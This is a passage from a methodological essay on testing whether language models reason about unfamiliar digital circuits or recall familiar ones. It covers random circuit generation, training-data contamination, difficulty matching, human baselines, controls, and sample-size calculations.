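| Structure | One loop through all the states | Random branches that depend on an input |
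| Size | 8 states | 16 or 32 states |
| Rules | The table applies once per tick | The table applies twice per tick |

Both versions can use the same table when only the names or the rules change. A new function, structure or size makes a different circuit, which needs to be compared with a familiar circuit of equal difficulty.

Experimenters should test each change alone and then in pairs, because two changes that are harmless alone can lower accuracy together. Le and colleagues found something like this when they gave small models ordinary software with misleading names. Accuracy was 33% when the new names were furthest in meaning from the originals and 36% when the models' uncertainty was most concentrated on names, compared with 32% for cases with little of either. When the two coincided, accuracy was only 21%, though that figure comes from just 80 answers. With five kinds of change, this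 design needs 16 conditions (a baseline, five single changes and ten pairs), half as many as testing every combination.

### How to show that a circuit is new

When the training data is secret, generating circuits at random gives the best assurance that a model hasn't seen them. Suppose a circuit visits each of n states once before returning to its start. The other n − 1 states can come in any order, so there are (n − 1)! possible sequences, or 5,040 for 8 states and about 1.3 trillion for 16. Even if a training set contained a million different 16-state sequences, the chance that a random one was among them would be less than one in a million.

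All these circuits have the same structure, a single loop. If the next state also depends on a one-bit input, an 8-state machine has 16 transitions, each of which can lead to any of the 8 states, so there are 8¹⁶ possible transition tables, or about 281 trillion. The generator that Wu and colleagues built for *LLM-FSM* already produces branching machines.

A random sequence can still resemble a familiar one. Four of the 5,040 eight-state sequences add a fixed amount at every tick, and only 1,625 share no step with an ordinary up-counter. The scrambled counter used earlier (0, 5, 2, 7, 1, 6, 3, 4) shares one step with the up-counter, from 3 to 4. Experimenters should decide before testing which resemblances to exclude.

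#### Dates

Many testers rely on recent material instead. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared the software that runs coding agents, partly on contest problems published more than 30 days after the latest stated training cut-off of any model in the study. Arjmandi also checked each model's identity before every phase, because a similarly named version of one model had a later cut-off.

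Stated training cut-offs are unreliable, however. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a cut-off of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, and that developers can add newer material in the later stages of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats the release date as the only strict limit on what a model could have seen. Any public circuit used in the experiment should therefore have been published after the model's release.

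Steady scores before and after a training cut-off don't prove that a test is free of material from the training data either. In *Test of Time* (2025), researchers had a language model write questions about papers known to be in the training data, and scores did not drop after the cut-off. So the fact that scores were no higher on older Tiny Tapeout projects doesn't prove that those projects were absent from the training data.

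#### Searchable training data

A few developers publish their training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between the output of OLMo models and their full training data. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, distinguish exact copies from renamed copies, edited copies, and code that does the same job in a different way. Their search tool covers only exact and renamed copies, because heavily altered code may not have a single identifiable source.

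Altered copies of test problems in training data matter a great deal. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and 1% of its pretraining data for problems equivalent in substance to those in two programming tests. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

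State machines allow a stricter search. A program can merge states that always behave alike, then renumber the resulting states in the order that a systematic traversal from reset first reaches them. Two machines that behave the same will then have identical state tables, whatever their original names, numbering or coding style. Researchers could run this program on their test circuits and on every state machine in an open training set, then look for matches.

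An experiment can also use an old circuit if the answer it asks for is new. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) asked models for the intermediate facts needed to prove properties of hardware. Some of the circuits had been public for years, but the researchers knew of no published versions of those facts.

### How to match difficulty

*ArchXBench* (2025) reports that models sometimes succeeded on AES encryption circuits but failed on Dadda multipliers, a less common type of fast multiplier. The team attributes this partly to familiarity. That may be right, but the circuits also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

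For a fair comparison, the unfamiliar circuits should match the familiar ones in gate count, logic depth (the longest chain of gates between registers), number of states and text length. A synthesis tool such as the open-source Yosys can count the gates. The experimenter can then generate thousands of random circuits and keep the closest match for each familiar one.

Three eight-state counters show how far this gets. Each is written as a table of eight lines, so the text is equally long. The parts listed are those that compute the next state:

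| Counter | States from 0 | Parts | Logic depth | Quickest route to the state after five ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Inverter, AND, two XORs | 2 | Add 5 |
| Gray code | 0, 1, 3, 2, 6, 7 | Inverter, inverted XOR, two multiplexers | 2 | Remember the sequence or its formula |
| Scrambled | 0, 5, 2, 7, 1, 6 | Two inverters, XOR, multiplexer | 2 | Look up five steps |

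The three circuits are close to equal in size, although matching them exactly would also require counting the gates inside each multiplexer. The question is still much easier for the ordinary counter, as the last column shows. A Gray-code counter, in which only one bit changes per tick, is a better comparison for the scrambled one. Its sequence is in many textbooks, but anyone who doesn't remember it has to look up every step. If a model does better on the Gray-code table than on random tables, memory is the likely reason.

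### Engineers as a baseline

Wu and colleagues suggest in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Experimenters can at least check whether their familiar and unfamiliar circuits are equally hard for people by giving them the same circuits.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, offer a model for such a study. Fifty computer science undergraduates each had 75 minutes to predict the outputs of 12 short programs, using only pencil and paper. Each program existed in five versions, and no student saw the same program twice. These are the percentages they got right:

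| Version of the program | All | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| Neutral names | 38.7 | 21.3 | 52.5 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 26.2 | 50.0 |
| Rearranged control flow | 34.2 | 25.8 | 42.6 |
| Neutral names and rearranged control flow | 31.1 | 15.9 | 48.2 |

Each version received about 120 answers, so each overall figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points. The small overall effect of renaming is well within that margin. It also averages large changes in opposite directions, which may come from the particular programs, since there were only ten in each language. Even the "original" version had a neutral function name, so the study probably understates how much names help.

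Le and colleagues compared these students with seven small models. The most experienced students, labeled "experts", scored 40% on the original programs and 56% on those with misleading names, and none of the models showed a similar pattern. The percentages fit 17 right answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, so the difference could easily be chance. The experts were undergraduates, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

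A study of circuits could reuse this design with hardware engineers. It should give them plenty of time, because the students took about a minute longer per question once the code had changed, and with misleading names their correct answers took longer than their wrong ones. If engineers with enough time lose three points on the unfamiliar circuits and a model loses twenty, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the model's drop.

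People's results can also show which circuits are hard. Le's team found that programs that were hard for students tended to be hard for the four reasoning models too, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. The correlation was almost zero for the other three models.

### Controls and contradictory names

Some of any drop in performance will come from noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes safeguards that would also work for circuits. One is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model under the same conditions, so any difference must be noise. Another is a positive control, which introduces a change known to have an effect and confirms that the test can detect that effect. For a counter, the experimenter could swap two numbers in the table and check that the model's answers change accordingly.

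A further control is to measure performance after neutral edits, such as adding brackets, changing the spacing or renaming `clk` to `clock`. In Aditi's study of assertions, extra brackets reduced performance more than neutral names did. A drop after switching to neutral names is therefore evidence that the model relies on names only if it is larger than the drop after neutral edits.

Each circuit should then appear in three versions, with an accurate, a neutral and a misleading name. For the scrambled counter, the names could be `shuffled_counter`, `m1` and `up_counter`. As before, the question should be one where the misleading name implies a specific wrong answer.

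### What to ask

The questions should require analysis of the given circuit, and a program should be able to score the answers.

| Task | How a program scores it | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| Give the state after five ticks | Simulation | 1 in 7 |
| Give the next five states | Simulation | 1 in 2,520 |
| Decide whether two circuits are equivalent | A solver | 1 in 2 |
| Find an input on which two circuits differ | Simulation of both circuits | Depends on the pair |

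The first two rates are for an eight-state loop and a guesser who has noticed that no state repeats.

Language models have had mixed results on yes-or-no questions about equivalence. *EquiBench* (2025) tested 17 models on pairs of ordinary programs. In its two hardest categories, the best scores were 62.3% and 68.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *SCRBench* (2026) found that by October 2026 stronger models had near-perfect scores on a similar task, while some weaker ones favoured one answer. A test should therefore contain equal numbers of equivalent and different pairs and report the score for each type. *SCRBench* also includes the harder task of identifying which of several edits changed the program's behaviour.

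*DeepRTL2* (2025) provides a precedent in hardware, with 400 pairs of designs. GPT-4o wrote the variants, and Yosys checked equivalence. However, all the pairs come from the 50 public designs in RTLLM. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) calls the use of language models for equivalence checking relatively immature.

Asking for an input that distinguishes two circuits makes guessing harder, if the experimenter chooses the pairs well. The correct and faulty decimal counters described earlier, with `cnt == 9` and `cnt >= 10`, behave the same for nine ticks after a reset and differ on the tenth. A random reset signal lasting 20 ticks distinguishes them about 0.6% of the time. But a model that always answered "never reset" would be right without reading either design. The experimenter should try default answers like this one on each pair, as well as random answers,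 and discard the pairs that these answers distinguish.

When two circuits are equivalent, the model could prove it. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) takes this approach with newly generated pairs of programs, using proofs that software can check.

If a model answers with a design, a solver should compare it with the reference. *VeriInteresting* (2026) notes that this takes more computing than simulation, but it takes little for circuits with a few dozen states.

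### With and without a simulator

Each model should take the test once without tools and once with a simulator. A model with a simulator can predict outputs just by running it, so its scores on that task measure whether it can use the tool. Finding an input that distinguishes two circuits still takes some thought, though a model could search by trial and error.

It can be hard to tell whether a closed model is working without tools. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) warn that a commercial system may include hidden instructions, filters or other software, and that its provider can change it without notice. They conclude that a closed model can prove that something is possible, but that explaining how a model does it requires at least the model's weights. If a closed model traced hundreds of random circuits,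 the result would therefore show that some system can do so. Testing an open model as well would rule out hidden tools for that model.

### How many circuits?

The best comparison gives a model both versions of every circuit, because differences between circuits then largely cancel out. Let d be the share of pairs in which the model gets one version right and the other wrong, and let δ be the drop to be detected. The number of pairs needed is about

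n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²)]² / δ².

The constant 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Suppose the model gets only the familiar version right in 14% of pairs and only the unfamiliar version right in 6%. Then d is 20%, δ is 8 points and n is 243. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses a slightly different approximation that gives 238.

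The answer depends heavily on d:

| Drop to detect | d = 10% | d = 20% | d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 1,254 |
| 8 points | 121 | 243 | 489 |
| 15 points | Impossible | 68 | 138 |

A pilot study can estimate d. In the results described earlier, d was 9% when GPT-5.4 answered reworded VerilogEval problems and 31% when a small DeepSeek model wrote assertions for renamed code. Arjmandi's comparisons used 80 tasks each, and one had a 95% interval from −10 to +7.5 points, which was too wide to rule out an 8-point drop.

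Very small tests can hardly support any conclusion. If a model gets 14 of 15 designs right, its 95% interval by the Wilson method runs from 70% to 99%. The exact method gives the slightly wider range quoted earlier for GPT-5 on the originals in *LiveVerilogEval*. The usual textbook formula gives 81% to 106%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

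#### Repeated answers and related questions

Asking five questions about each of 50 circuits gives a less precise result than asking one question about each of 250 circuits. If answers about the same circuit have a correlation of 0.5, the 250 answers carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. Miller found that ignoring this grouping can make the margin of error look a third of its true size.

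Asking the same question several times reduces the noise in a model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores noisier.

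#### Many comparisons

Comparing 15 changed conditions with the baseline at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 54% of the time if the comparisons were independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library, includes Holm's correction for this. The correction's strictest step raises the number of circuits needed from 243 to about 440. Experimenters can limit this increase by choosing one or two main comparisons in advance.

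#### Showing that there was no drop

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the scores stayed the same. To show that unfamiliar circuits don't affect a model's scores, the experimenter has to fix a limit in advance and show that any drop is smaller than that limit. For a limit of 5 points, with d still at 20% and no real drop, this takes about 495 circuits, more than are needed to detect an 8-point drop.

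### Objections

Engineers don't write random circuits, so a model's failure on them may be weak evidence about its practical ability. That is a good reason to give failure less weight than success, because a model that succeeds on circuits with no familiar pattern can't be relying on one. Real hardware does contain arbitrary-looking tables, such as the one AES uses to replace each byte with another. The experimenter can also include recent Tiny Tapeout designs from Ghorab and colleagues and check whether the same models do well on these and on the random circuits.

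A model may also fail because it stopped early or reached a token or time limit. Le's team found that the accuracy of the strongest reasoning models collapsed under tight token limits. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 runs cut off by the time limit had already produced a correct solution. Testers should use the highest reasoning setting, count cut-off answers separately and ask for short final answers. They could also provide worked examples. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 16 examples of addition in unusual number bases, its accuracy moved closer to its base-10 accuracy but remained lower.

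Publishing the test will make it familiar to models. Researchers can publish the generator and draw new circuits for each round, which prevents models from memorising answers but not from learning the format. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a reasoning test called MuSR, its accuracy also rose by about 20 points on the other half, but not on a related test. Experimenters should keep a second, unpublished generator with a different style. If a model improves on the public generator's circuits but not on the private one's, it has probably learned the format.

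Even perfect results would show only that a model can trace circuits, not how it learned to. It may have learned from Verilog, from Python or from random state machines that its developer generated. As argued earlier, a learned procedure can be reasoning whatever its origin. Studying the origin would require models with open training data.

### Reading the results

| Pattern of results | What it favours |
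|---|---|
| High scores on textbook circuits only, with wrong answers elsewhere that match a textbook circuit | Recall or template retrieval |
| Guessing with neutral names, the implied answers with misleading ones, and little effect from neutral edits | Name-driven shortcuts |
| Right answers on some random circuits and wrong answers on the rest that fit a simple rule | Partial rules |
| Any drop below the preset limit for names, function and structure; steady accuracy per step as size grows; correct use of new rules | A general procedure |
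| Neutral edits lower scores as much as new names do | Ambiguous: any edit may disturb the model |
| Engineers' scores fall as much as the model's | Ambiguous: the unfamiliar circuits may be harder |
| Good predictions but few distinguishing inputs found | Ambiguous: the model may trace well but search badly |
| Success only with a simulator | Ambiguous: the simulator may do the tracing |
| No significant drop, but a wide interval | Ambiguous: there were too few circuits |

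A model that mixes methods will fit several rows, and its wrong answers can help measure the mixture. In an eight-state loop, a random wrong answer about the state after five ticks will match the answer implied by the name about one time in six. If half of a model's wrong answers match it, the name probably caused many of them, even if the model gets most circuits right.
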